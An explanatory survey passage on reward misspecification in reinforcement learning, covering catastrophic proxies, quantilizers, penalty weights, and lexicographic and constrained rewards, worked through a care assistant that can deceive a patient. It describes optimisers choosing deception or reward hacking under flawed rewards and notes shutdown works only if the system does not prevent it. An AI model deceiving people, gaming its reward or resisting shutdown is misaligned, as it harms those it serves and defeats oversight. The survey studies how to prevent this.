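The last two are equivalent if the function is bounded. The formula for fine-tuning with a KL penalty of strength β fits this definition, with k = 1/β.

A proxy is η-catastrophic if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser, expected human value ends up at or below η as k grows without limit. If η is the lowest value of any state, the proxy is called catastrophic. The definition is so demanding that the care assistant's reward isn't η-catastrophic for any η below the best value, because M and L tie and some optimisers would settle on M. If L gave 5.5 units of help, L would be the only maximum, and the reward would be η-catastrophic for η = −0.5.

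In the first of three frameworks, the world has finitely many states, and training guarantees that the proxy is wrong about at most a fraction β of them. (This β is an error rate, not the strength of a penalty.) Both functions use a scale from 0, the worst imaginable, to 1, the best. If people consider no state perfect, a catastrophic proxy can pass the test exactly when β is at least 1 divided by the number of states. In other words, one error is enough. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a railway junction where an agent controls two switches:

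| State | Human value | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The proxy is right about three of the four states. If all four start out equally likely, the KL formula gives a 25 per cent chance of a crash at k = 0, 70 per cent at k = 10 and 99 per cent at k = 50. With 20 switches there are about a million states, so ruling out a proxy that is wrong about only one of them requires an error rate below about one in a million.

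If people consider some states perfect, the proxy is less able to cause harm, because a bad state can't score above 1. A catastrophic proxy must then underrate every perfect state as well as overrate the worst one. With 9 perfect states out of 100, and at least three different levels of human value, that takes 10 errors.

In the second framework, the world is continuous, and a proxy passes the test if the probability that it differs from human value by more than α is below β. However small α and β are, some catastrophic proxy still passes. Cross and colleagues construct one by adding a thin spike to the human value function at its lowest point. A random sample almost never includes a thin enough spike, but a powerful optimiser ends up there. The 2e bound gives no useful protection, because the gap between the proxy and human value at the top of the spike is as large as the whole scale.

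Their third framework addresses Neth's point. The proxy increases with every attribute that people care about, but may trade them off differently than people do. An optimiser can therefore only end up at a Pareto-optimal point. When the possible attribute levels are bounded, an η-catastrophic proxy of this kind exists exactly when some Pareto-optimal point has a human value of η or less. For example, a restaurant agent's proxy may reward both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, yet lead the agent to sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

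### Whether training would find the worst proxy

These theorems prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test, but they don't show that training would produce one. Cross and colleagues say this and describe the proxy with the spike as "not particularly natural". Estimating the danger would require knowing how likely training is to produce each proxy, which their model doesn't include.

In the railway example, suppose training makes a single error, in a random state, and gives that state a random value between 0 and 1. The crash gets the highest proxy reward only if the error falls on it (one chance in four) and the value is above 0.9 (one in ten), a probability of 2.5 per cent. The risk can be higher in a larger world. If there are a million disastrous states and the proxy overrates one in 10,000 of them this badly, there are about 100 that an optimiser could find.

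For trade-offs, the size of the error matters. In Neth's example, a proxy that gives happiness twice its proper weight leads to x = 3.74 and y = 2.74. The total is 6.47 instead of 6.64, a loss of under 3 per cent. The optimiser gives up beauty completely only if the proxy overweights happiness by a factor of 19 or more. The effects are this mild because the resource constraint is curved, so each extra unit of happiness requires giving up more beauty than the last. With a straight-line constraint, even a small error in the weights can make the optimiser give up one of the two completely.

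Evidence from practice is mixed. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who built flawed rewards for nine settings and found reward hacking in five. Skalse and colleagues add that developers have usually been able to avoid reward hacking so far, with some care. But they cite cases in which true reward rose with the proxy for a while and then collapsed suddenly, so a proxy's good record under weak optimisation is little evidence of how it will perform under stronger optimisation.

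### Mistaking means for ends

People often approve of something because of what it leads to. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state environment to show that a reward can do great damage if it fails to separate such means from ends. In a medical version, a patient has routine days worth 0, painful test days worth −1 and treatment days worth 20. Each routine day has a one-in-fifteen chance of being followed by a test day. After a test, the assistant can either send the patient for treatment or repeat the test. Treatment leads back to routine days.

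The best policy always moves on to treatment. An average cycle then has 15 routine days, one test and one treatment, for an average benefit of (20 − 1)/17 = 1.12 per day. Under this policy, a test day is a good sign because treatment comes next. The third column below gives the total benefit from starting on each kind of day, including that day, compared with starting on a routine day. The last column is a reward made up of 87 per cent immediate benefit and 13 per cent total benefit.

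| Day | Immediate benefit | Total benefit | Mixed reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Test | −1 | 16.8 | 1.31 |
| Treatment | 20 | 18.9 | 19.85 |

Under the mixed reward, moving on to treatment earns (1.31 + 19.85)/17 = 1.24 per day, while repeating the test earns 1.31, so the optimiser repeats the painful test every day. Its average true reward is then −1, the worst possible. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed amount of mixing, however small, has this effect if treatment is valuable enough and test opportunities are rare enough.

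Standard ways of learning rewards can cause this confusion. When people compare two short stretches of behaviour, they may consider where each is heading, while the learning method assumes they judge only what has already happened. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people compare single steps and choose according to future benefit, then with enough data the learned reward equals the total benefit plus a constant. That would be the third column of the table, with no weight on immediate benefit.

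A designer who wants to encourage progress can avoid this by using Ng's form of extra reward, under which the assistant gains nothing extra by staying on test days.

The theorem about slight mixing covers only this environment. Marklund and colleagues expect similar problems wherever the best states are hard to revisit and some promising but unpleasant state is easy to stay in. They leave a general theorem to later work.

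### How much a safe objective has to specify

In a later paper, *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much a designer must tell a highly capable agent to make its objective safe. They study rewards that depend only on outcomes. In their setting, the agent knows its environment perfectly and maximises a proxy that the designer fixed in advance.

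They compare two kinds of ignorance. A robot with random, untrained behaviour probably falls over and does little harm. A superintelligent robot that maximises a random reward may rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. They call a result catastrophic if its value is below a threshold T, which lies between the values of these two baselines. Let ε stand for the value of maximising the best uninformed reward plus half a standard deviation, and let a be the greatest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this much information about the true reward:

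(1/a) × [T log(T/ε) + (1 − T) log((1 − T)/(1 − ε))].

The bracket roughly measures how hard it is to identify a safe outcome. The factor 1/a appears because that outcome may be unattainable, so the designer has to supply a long list of alternatives.

With T = 0.5 and ε = 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is smaller than many language models. Marklund and colleagues suggest that for an agent that maintains a company's software, specifying one outcome might take terabytes and the list might need millions or billions of outcomes. Whether a safe objective is achievable therefore depends on ε and a, which nobody has measured.

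The theorem also assumes that the true reward of each outcome is independent of all the others, so learning that one lie is bad would reveal nothing about the next. In a second version, the designer can sort outcomes into groups whose members all have the same value, and a becomes the chance of reaching a chosen group. Marklund and colleagues argue that this barely helps, but they assume that all outcomes in a group are equally attainable, which is doubtful for broad groups. A care assistant has almost no chance of producing one particular conversation, but it can nearly always produce some conversation without a lie. If all conversations without a lie really had the same value, a would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 4 bits.

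Rewards that judge the agent's actions directly are outside the theorem, and so are objectives that the designer keeps correcting during use.

### Optimising less

If the proxy can't be made safe, the designer can optimise it less. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however little information the proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy optimised by some limited amount does better than uninformed behaviour, provided that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true value. They call this Goldilocks' Law. It is also only an existence result, so it doesn't show which proxy to use or how much to optimise it.

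One option is to stop optimising before the true reward can start to fall. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tests a rule for doing this. The rule prevented the decline in every experiment, but stopping early lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment. Neth considers a looser version, in which people switch the system off when they notice things getting worse. This works only if they notice in time and the system does not prevent the shutdown.

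Another option is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the robot reaches the best state if the proxy always covers the attributes that currently matter most and least, and all other attributes stay fixed. Neth replies that a designer who could measure all of this would hardly need a proxy.

Jessica Taylor proposed a third option, the quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises. It takes a base distribution of actions, such as those a human might take, ranks them by expected utility, and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so if the proxy overlooks some harm, the expected harm is also at most 1/q times as large.

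Suppose that human carers choose N and M equally often and deceive 1 per cent of the time, by choosing the version of L with 5.5 units of help. The reward r ranks L first, then M, then N:

| Fraction q | Share of L | Average moral value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1% | 0.99 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 1.95 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.75 |
| 0.02 | 50% | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 100% | −0.50 |

At q = 0.5, the quantilizer nearly reaches the best possible value of 2, although deception still gets the highest reward. With the same reward and starting point, a KL penalty of any strength reaches at most about 1.84.

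The LessWrong post *When to use quantilization* explains how the right method depends on what the proxy reward can miss. If the proxy can miss unlimited harm but no benefit, a quantilizer gets the highest proxy reward of any method with the same limit on harm. A maximiser has no such limit, because the one action it chooses might cause all the harm the proxy misses. If that harm has a known maximum, maximising the proxy may be better. If the proxy can miss both unlimited harm and unlimited benefit, only plain imitation has a guarantee.

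The guarantee is only as good as the base distribution. If the starting model picks L 40 per cent of the time and M 10 per cent, as in the earlier example with equal rewards, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 picks L 80 per cent of the time. The limit also weakens over repeated decisions. Ten choices with q = 0.1 can make a particular sequence up to ten billion times as likely as under the base distribution. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but assumes that the costs are independent.

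Choosing q is also an open problem. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares a quantilizer to someone picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten one, and asks how to estimate the expected error or decide what risk is acceptable. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) questions whether the method is worth using, because it restricts the agent's planning everywhere, including where the proxy is accurate. How much performance this sacrifices depends on how good the base distribution already is. For the care assistant, half of what human carers do is honest and helpful, so a quantilizer loses very little. It would lose much more on a task like finding a new drug, where almost nothing in the base distribution works.

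## Keeping a single number: larger penalties and richer states

A designer who doesn't want to limit the optimiser can fix the reward instead and still keep it a single number. The simplest fix for the care assistant is a larger penalty for deception. *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (2024), a systematic review, found that a significant number of systems encode ethics in the reward, in some cases only as a penalty for unethical behaviour.

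### How large the penalty has to be

If the reward is h − wd, where w is the penalty for one unit of deception, N (no help) and M (modest honest help) still get 0 and 2, while L (large help by deceiving) gets 5 − w and S gets 3 − w. M beats L once w exceeds 3. Once w exceeds 5, N also beats L, and every honest outcome beats every deceptive one.

This is enough if the assistant knows what its actions will cause. But suppose a plan gives 5 units of help and has a 1 per cent chance of deceiving the patient by one unit. Its expected reward is 5 − 0.01w, so honest inaction has a higher expected reward only if w exceeds 500. If the chance is ε, w must exceed 5/ε, which is 5 million for a one-in-a-million chance. As with the fatal overdose, no finite penalty is large enough for every ε above zero.

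Only a designer who gives honesty strict priority needs a penalty w above 500, and that designer could use Hausner's lexicographic vectors instead. Under v, which has a weight of 6, the risky plan is worth 4.94 and the assistant should choose it.

A single number can still give honesty strict priority in a finite problem. Suppose that the help provided by any two options differs by at most H, and that their expected amounts of deception, if different, differ by at least p. Switching to the more honest option then gains at least wp and loses at most H, so any w above H/p puts honesty first. With H = 5 and p = 0.01, the threshold is again 500. The threshold depends on the smallest difference in risk between options, not on the smallest risk. If two plans have a 1 per cent and a 1.1 per cent chance of a one-unit deception, w may have to exceed 5,000.

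A designer who doesn't know p has to guess, and can't tell from the reward if the guess is bad. With w = 500, a plan with a 0.5 per cent chance of deception has an expected reward of 2.5, which is more than M's. An assistant that chose such a plan every day would deceive the patient about five times in 1,000 days and still earn a higher average reward than an honest one.

Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a similar threshold for step-by-step tasks. They consider unsafe states that end the task, and show that a safe reward for entering one is anything below

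(R_min − R_max) × D/C.

R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest ordinary rewards, D is the longest expected time to finish, and C is the smallest difference between two policies in their chance of finishing safely. With rewards from −1 to 0, D = 20 and C = 0.01, the threshold is −2,000. With any penalty below that, every optimal policy minimises the chance of an unsafe ending, whatever the task. In some tasks a milder penalty also works because the reward for ending safely is large enough, so the theorem is wrong to say that any milder penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. The definition of C should also exclude pairs of equally safe policies, since otherwise C would be zero in most environments.

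Since C is hard to calculate, their agent estimates the penalty from the highest and lowest values it has learned to expect. In a simulated navigation task, it collided far less often than agents trained with three standard methods, two of which were designed to respect constraints. But the method treats all unsafe states as equally bad, although Nangue Tasse and colleagues acknowledge that breaking a vase is less serious than hitting a baby. In unpredictable environments, the agent also raises its penalty by accidentally entering unsafe states. A care assistant that learned this way would have to deceive people, at least in simulation, before it learned not to.

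Delayed harm needs a larger penalty too. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) calculates how large the penalty must be to deter an unsafe action that leads to disaster within a known number of steps, after which the agent receives the penalty at every step. If ordinary rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is 0.9, the same argument gives a penalty of about 1.9 per step for a disaster ten steps away and about 193 per step for one fifty steps away.

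### Calculating the weight by ethical embedding

Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, calculate the weight instead of guessing it. Their method, ethical embedding, has five steps:

1. Write the ordinary task reward, R₀.
2. Write an ethical reward with two parts. R_N deducts 1 for each breach of a norm, and R_E adds up to 1 for a praiseworthy action.
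3. Find the policies that are optimal for some positive weight on the ethical reward. These make up the convex hull.
4. Take the two policies on the hull with the highest ethical totals, and calculate the weight at which the more ethical one overtakes the other.
5. Train the agent on R₀ + w(R_N + R_E), with w above that weight.

Their example is a game in which an agent finds garbage blocking its way. It can throw the garbage aside, which may hit another agent, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The agent earns 20 for reaching its destination and loses 1 at every other step. Hitting someone has an ethical reward of −1, and using the bin has one of +1. The convex hull contains three policies:

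| Policy | Task total | Ethical total | Optimal when w is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: ignores the other agent | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: obeys the norm | 1.43 | 0.12 | 5.2 to 7 |
| Ethical: always uses the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

The ethical policy overtakes the regimented one when 0.59 + 0.24w exceeds 1.43 + 0.12w, which happens at w = 7. With a weight of 7.1, a standard learning algorithm settled on the ethical policy in under 1,500 episodes. (The paper prints the weight as 0.71 at one point, but the unethical policy would win at that weight.)

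Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues prove that if the environment is finite and at least one policy is ethical, some weight on the ethical reward makes every optimal policy ethical. An ethical policy never breaches a norm and earns as much praise as any policy could. The optimal policies also do as well at the task as any ethical policy can. The proof works because each less ethical policy falls short on the ethical total by some positive amount, so a large enough weight outweighs any advantage it has at the task.

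The second condition is hard to meet. If the care assistant's designer counts help as praiseworthy, L earns the most praise but breaches the norm against deception, so no policy is ethical and the theorem doesn't apply. The designer can instead treat help as the task and deception as the breach. M is then the ethical policy, L is the policy compared with it, and the method gives w > 3, as before. The condition also fails if every policy has some chance of breaching a norm. The theorem in *ROSARL* covers that case because it requires only the lowest achievable risk.

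*Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) tested the method on a simulated robot that delivers packages across a bridge. The robot must not push people off the bridge and should rescue anyone who falls into the water. The required weight was 0.53 if the robot always started in the same state, but 3.56 if it could start in any state. The higher figure comes from a state in which the robot is about to deliver its package and has to turn back for a rescue.

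Dargasz trained the robot with a weight of 3.45, slightly below the calculated minimum. In 1,000 test episodes it delivered every package, pushed nobody, and carried out a rescue in all 874 episodes that needed one. In another environment, with a weight of 2.39, the robot walked around the delivery point when it started next to it, probably because a delivery ended the episode and any chance of a rescue. It also took the shortest route to a person in the water who was in no danger of drowning, although a small detour would have let it deliver the package on the way. Dargasz thinks the detour would probably be morally permissible, so giving ethics strict priority may itself be the wrong aim.

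### Putting the missing feature into the state

A penalty can only apply to what the state records. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in Craftax, a survival game in which killing harmless animals is an easy way to get food. The game's achievement flags record only the first kill of each kind of animal, so a penalty based on them would treat killing one cow and killing ten alike. Singh and colleagues therefore counted deaths. A second task allowed agents to kill hostile creatures only in self-defence, but the detector measured only how far away the creature was, so it classed killing a distant attacker as an unprovoked attack. The state would have to record whether the creature was attacking to distinguish self-defence from an unprovoked attack.

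The designer can also add a record of the past, such as whether the assistant made a promise. Singh and colleagues used a running count of kills to express a rule that allows at most one kill per episode. A fixed penalty per kill can't express this rule, because the penalty is the same for the second kill as for the first. Their formula multiplies the game score by a factor close to 1 while the agent stays within its allowance and close to 0 after that, then subtracts a point per kill. An episode with a game score of 34 is worth about 32.9 after one kill and −1.9 after two. Some trainers of language models use a similar gate, giving one reward only once the model has met the condition for another.

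At each step the agent receives the change in the formula's value as its reward, and it can see its running totals. It killed more than one animal in 0.4 per cent of about 2,400 episodes, compared with 13.8 per cent for an agent that had a fixed penalty per kill and a slightly higher game score. A control agent that saw the same totals but had a fixed penalty did about as well as other fixed-penalty agents. Adding a feature to the agent's observations is therefore not enough, because the reward must also depend on it.

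Adding features to the state makes learning harder, since ten extra yes-or-no features can multiply the number of states by 1,024. Discounting also reduces performance. With γ = 0.99, the step-by-step rewards only approximate the formula, which lowered the result in the animal task by about 3 points.

Singh and colleagues also fitted the formula to pairs of episodes that they had labelled by rule. In the self-defence task, the state recorded the right feature, but no episode in the data had more than one violation, so the data didn't show how to score several. At high game scores, the fitted formula rated episodes with three violations above episodes with one.

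### Breaking a tie with a small bonus

If a reward is right except for a tie, a small bonus can break the tie. The original reward h − 3d gives 2 to both M and L. Adding 0.1 for honesty raises M to 2.1 and N to 0.1, and leaves L at 2 and S at 0. Any bonus smaller than the smallest gap between different rewards, here 2, breaks the ties without changing the ranking of any other pair.

For the same reason, a small bonus can't correct a wrong ranking. L still outscores N, although v ranks N higher. Reversing that pair requires a bonus above 2, which has the same effect on these four outcomes as raising w above 5.

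A small bonus may also have little effect on training. In the earlier fine-tuning example, the model was four times as likely to produce L as M. With a KL penalty of strength β = 1, the bonus multiplies M's share relative to L's by e^0.1, or about 1.1, so L is still 3.6 times as likely as M. M overtakes L only when β is below about 0.07. If the designer uses a learned reward model, its errors may easily exceed 0.1 and hide the bonus.

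### What large penalties cost

Recent experiments show that large penalties can work. An unpenalised agent in the Craftax task killed a harmless animal in 95 per cent of episodes and scored 37.1 points on average. Each kill was worth roughly 2.5 points. With a penalty of 1 per kill, the agent still killed in 76 per cent of episodes. A penalty of 10 reduced that to 1 per cent and lowered the average score to 31.8.

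Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, compared a low and a high penalty in two simulated tasks where the ideal path led outside the safe area:

| Task | Penalty | Safe episodes | Typical position error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle keeping to a lane | Low | 1.8% | 0.53 m |
| Vehicle keeping to a lane | High | 100% | 1.11 m |
| Drone flying a loop under a ceiling | Low | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
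| Drone flying a loop under a ceiling | High | 99.9% | 1.14 m |

Some of the extra error in the lane task was unnecessary. Yun and colleagues also built a controller that corrects unsafe actions before carrying them out. It was safe in every episode, with an error of 0.53 m, but it needs a model of how the vehicle moves.

A penalty's effect on safety also depends on the rest of the training objective. *Viability of Future Actions* (2025) notes that a large enough finite penalty normally has the same solution as a constraint. If training also rewards varied behaviour, the penalty can only bring the agent within a chosen tolerance of safety. A KL penalty has a similar effect. With β = 1 and the care assistant's original mix of outcomes, a deception weight of 6 leaves 12 per cent of outcomes deceptive. A weight of 11 reduces that to below 0.1 per cent, and a weight of 20 to about one in nine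 million, but no finite weight reduces it to zero.

The shape of the penalty also matters. *CSPO* (2026) points out that smooth penalties, such as quadratic ones, typically match a constraint exactly only as their coefficient goes to infinity. For example, if x units of deception bring x units of help and a penalty of ρx², the reward is highest at x = 1/(2ρ), which is above zero for any finite ρ. A linear penalty such as wd avoids this problem.

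*CSPO* also warns that large coefficients can make the training signal noisier and the agent too cautious. The care assistant's risky plan shows where the noise comes from. With w = 500, the plan earns 5 in 99 per cent of trials and −495 in the 1 per cent that involve deception, for an average of 0. Until the first deception occurs, every trial earns 5. Estimating the average to within about half a unit takes roughly 10,000 trials. If the risk is one in a million and w is raised to 5 million to keep the average at 0, it takes about 100 million.

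A single large penalty can also make all other differences in reward negligible. Many training algorithms divide rewards by their standard deviation. In a batch split evenly between N and M, the standard deviation is 1, so the two differ by 2 standard deviations. If one outcome in a hundred is L with w = 500, the standard deviation rises to about 49, and the difference between helping and not helping shrinks to 0.04 standard deviations. The assistant then learns very little about how to help.

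Rounding can create new ties. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format widely used to train neural networks, −495 and −497 both round to −496. L and S then have the same reward, although L gives more help for the same deception.

A penalty weight that works in one environment may not work in another, and Dargasz's figures of 0.53 and 3.56 show that the weight needed can differ even between starting states. The weight also depends on the units. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) found that recording a smaller number for falling into a hole required a larger penalty weight to get similar results.

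Rigley, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *ME*, ask why a punishment should be −10 rather than −50, and note that papers on self-driving cars have used penalties from −10 to −1,000 for a collision. They set five reward functions by hand for each of three drone tasks and tested each function in five grid worlds. Performance varied with both the reward values and the grid. In one task, drones often flew where they would scare wildlife despite the penalties, but a drone with a reward based on an ecological model disturbed no animals.

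Rigley and colleagues recommend taking values from such models. For a drone carrying a defibrillator, they use a formula that puts the patient's chance of survival at about 21 per cent after five minutes and 14 per cent after ten. The formula gives a reason for how heavily each delay counts relative to the others, but they still chose by hand the 50 points given for arriving. In that task, the model-based reward performed only as well as the best hand-set one.

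None of these repairs makes the agent's reasons visible in its total reward. Dargasz points out that one can judge an agent trained on a combined reward only by its returns. In one test, the robot had learned when and where people fell into the water in that particular simulation, so it went to the place where a person was about to fall and waited there. This might look like concern for the person. A designer who builds the total from separate parts can at least log each part before adding them. The log would show how much the robot earned from deliveries and rescues, but not why it waited by the water.

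## Using several numbers: ranked, constrained and vector rewards

A designer can also give the agent a reward vector, with a separate reward for each consideration. The care assistant's vector could be (−d, h), where −d measures honesty and h measures help. N is then (0, 0), M is (0, 2), L is (−1, 5) and S is (−1, 3). All four vectors differ, so M (modest honest help) and L (larger help by deceiving) are no longer tied. But the assistant can still do only one thing at a time, so it needs a rule for choosing between vectors.

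### Ranking the rewards

If the lexicographic rule puts honesty first, N and M tie at 0 and the assistant picks M because M helps more. If the rule puts help first, the assistant picks L.

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms that learn to follow this rule. One of them estimates, for each reward separately, the discounted total that would follow each action. To choose an action, the agent works down the ranking:

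1. Start with all the available actions.
2. Discard any action whose estimated honesty is more than a small tolerance τ below the best.
3. Among the rest, discard any action whose estimated help is more than τ below the best.
4. Do the same for any further rewards, then pick at random from whatever is left.

When the agent estimates how much it will help in the future, it can assume that its later actions will also pass the honesty test. Otherwise it would count help that it could give only by lying later.

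The tolerance, or slack, is there because the estimates are never exact. If the assistant estimates M's honesty at −0.001 and N's at 0, without slack it chooses N, however much more M would help. But slack also permits some dishonesty. With τ = 0.01, the assistant accepts a plan that gives 5 units of help and has a 1 per cent chance of deceiving the patient. With τ = 1, all four outcomes pass the honesty test and the assistant picks L.

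Slack can also make the choice between two options depend on a third. Suppose three plans have vectors of (0, 0), (−0.01, 1) and (−0.02, 2), and τ is 0.01. The assistant rejects the third plan as too dishonest and picks the second. If the first plan becomes unavailable, the best remaining honesty score is −0.01. The third plan is within τ of that score, so the assistant switches to it.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a lexicographically optimal policy in finite environments if τ is smaller than every difference in value between two actions. As printed, this condition fails whenever two actions tie, which is exactly when the lower rewards matter, so it should presumably apply only to actions with unequal values. For larger τ, they prove that the eventual loss on each of the top two rewards is at most τ/(1 − γ). With τ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this bound allows a loss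 of 1, or one unit of deception. The proofs also require the agent to keep trying every action in every state, so they don't guarantee its honesty during training.

A second kind of algorithm adjusts the policy directly. It improves honesty first, then improves help more slowly while keeping honesty close to the level already reached. Skalse and colleagues show that each update amounts to following a weighted sum of the objectives, whose weights the algorithm keeps adjusting. The designer doesn't have to guess the weights, but the agent still learns from a combined signal.

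Ranking honesty first can mean that helpfulness never affects the choice, just as ranking the prevention of deaths first would. If honesty includes avoiding misunderstandings, every sentence the assistant says carries some risk of one, so silence always ranks highest. Slack treats near-ties as ties, which lets helpfulness affect the choice again, but it has the drawback described above.

### Limiting the average

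A constrained method maximises one reward while keeping the expected totals of the others within set limits. If the care assistant must keep expected deception at 0, it picks M. If the limit is 0.2, the best policy picks M 80 per cent of the time and L 20 per cent. This gives 2.6 units of help on average, but the assistant lies to one patient in five, chosen at random.

The usual algorithm subtracts λ points for each unit of deception. It raises λ when average deception is above the limit and lowers it when average deception is below. In this example, M is best when λ is above 3 and L is best when it is below, so λ settles around 3. The agent is then maximising h − 3d, the original reward, under which L and M tie. The limit only determines how often the agent picks each one.

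A limit on an average also does not restrict how bad the worst case can be. An average of 0.2 allows one deception of 100 units in every 500 conversations. Some methods instead limit the average over the worst cases. If the worst 5 per cent of conversations may average at most 0.2 units of deception, the assistant can pick L in at most 1 per cent of all conversations.

Shakerinava and colleagues find that in a finite lexicographic problem with discounting, some policy that never randomises is optimal from every starting state. In a constrained problem, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent is likely to start. They attribute the difference to the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, since lexicographic problems violate only continuity, while constrained problems also violate independence.

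This dependence on the start can be morally odd. Suppose a lie would give an anxious patient 3 extra units of help and a calm patient 1, and expected deception may be at most 0.1, or one lie per ten patients on average. If every patient is anxious, the assistant lies to 10 per cent of them. If half are anxious, it lies to 20 per cent of the anxious patients and none of the calm ones. If only 5 per cent are anxious, it lies to all of them and to about 5 per cent of the calm ones. An anxious patient's chance of hearing the truth therefore depends on who the other patients are. An assistant that ranked honesty first would tell every patient the truth.

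A limit can also be impossible to meet. If L and S are the only options, no policy keeps deception at 0, so a constrained method with that limit has no solution. The lexicographic rule still picks L, which is as honest as S and more helpful. Skalse and colleagues count this as an advantage because the designer doesn't need to know in advance how much safety is achievable.

### Which policies several rewards can single out

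Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, asks when a set of rewards, each with a minimum total, can separate acceptable policies from unacceptable ones. Every acceptable policy must reach all the minimums, and every unacceptable one must miss at least one. This is possible exactly when no unacceptable policy's discounted visit counts are a weighted average of the acceptable policies' counts. Abel and colleagues' algorithm also uses discounted visit counts. When separation is possible, it requires at most one reward per unacceptable policy.

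The proof is geometric. Each reward with a minimum defines a flat boundary through the space of visit counts. If a bad policy lies outside the region spanned by the good ones, some boundary separates it from them. Policies that never randomise are corners of the space, so they are never averages of other policies. Several rewards can therefore separate any two sets of such policies, unless a good policy and a bad one have identical counts. Two assistants have identical counts if they differ only in how they would respond to a request nobody makes.

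This covers the earlier example, in which the assistant should either promise to read to the patient and do so, or make no promise and clean the kitchen. If Friday's state leaves out the promise, no single Markov reward makes just those two policies optimal. But suppose the assistant scores 1 for promising and 1 for cleaning, with γ = 0.9. Promising and then reading scores 1, and cleaning without having promised scores 0.9. Promising and then cleaning, which breaks the promise, scores 1.9, and reading without having promised scores 0. Requiring a total between 0.5 and 1.5 separates the good policies from the bad. In Miura's terms, the upper limit is a minimum of −1.5 on a second reward, which is the first with its sign reversed.

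This scheme fails for randomised policies. An assistant that tosses one coin on Monday and another on Friday has an expected total of 0.95, which is within both limits, but it breaks a promise in a quarter of weeks. Its visit counts are halfway between those of the two good policies, so by Miura's theorem no number of extra rewards could exclude it. Recording the promise in the state would exclude it, and one reward would then be enough.

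Miura's result covers only limits, not how to choose among the policies that meet them. Miura leaves sets of Pareto-optimal policies to later work.

### Keeping the vector and choosing later

An agent can also keep the whole vector and list the Pareto-optimal options. For the care assistant these are M and L, since M gives more help than N, and L more than S, with equal honesty in each case. This rules out N and S but doesn't decide between M and L, which the original reward couldn't separate either. Ghasemi and Crowley call the choice of a policy from the Pareto set "fundamentally underdetermined".

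*Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Vamplew, Foale and colleagues, 2024) explains that a utility function can turn each policy's vector of total rewards into one number if the designer knows how the objectives should combine. The function need not be a weighted sum. The generalised Gini function sorts the entries from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest, which protects whoever or whatever is doing worst. The Nash function multiplies the entries together and takes the appropriate root.

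Suppose that three care plans give two patients the benefits shown, and the Gini weights are 0.7 and 0.3:

| Benefits to the two patients | Sum | Gini | Nash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 and 5 | 10 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 8 and 4 | 12 | 5.2 | 5.7 |

Both functions put the plan that neglects a patient last, but the Gini ranking depends on units. If the designer records the second patient's benefit in units ten times as large, the first plan still scores 3.0 but the third drops to about 2.7. The Nash ranking doesn't change, because rescaling one patient's benefit multiplies every plan's score by the same factor.

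For honesty and help, the Gini function ranks M above L if the lower entry gets more than three-quarters of the weight, and below L if it gets less. The Nash function doesn't work here because L has a negative entry. The designer must also apply these functions to totals rather than to each step. An assistant that visits one patient on Monday and the other on Tuesday gives both equal care over the two days, even though one of them gets none on each day.

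If nobody knows the right utility function in advance, the agent can learn a policy for each plausible trade-off and choose among them once it is in use. The care assistant would store M for deception weights above 3 and L for weights below 3, so changing the weight would require no retraining. Vamplew and colleagues describe an agent by Harland and colleagues that watches how a person reacts to each action. If the person seems displeased, the agent apologises, revises its estimate of their preferences and switches to a policy that fits.

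For the care assistant, this would mean that a patient has to discover a lie before the assistant stops lying. It would also keep a deceptive policy available to anyone who sets the weight low enough. A third difficulty is the number of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues report that most work handles two to four, while one well-known theory of basic human values lists ten. A separate objective for each person affected could bring the total to thousands.

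### Ranked moral norms in a benchmark

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies ranking to moral norms. Its Morality Chain is a strict ranking of norms, each of which prescribes or prohibits something. A policy gets a score from 0 to 1 on each norm, and a weighted sum combines the scores. The lowest norm has a weight of 1. To find each higher norm's weight, the method adds 1 to the sum of all the weights below it, then divides the total by β, the smallest difference in score that should count. With two norms and β = 0.01, the weights are 200 and 1.

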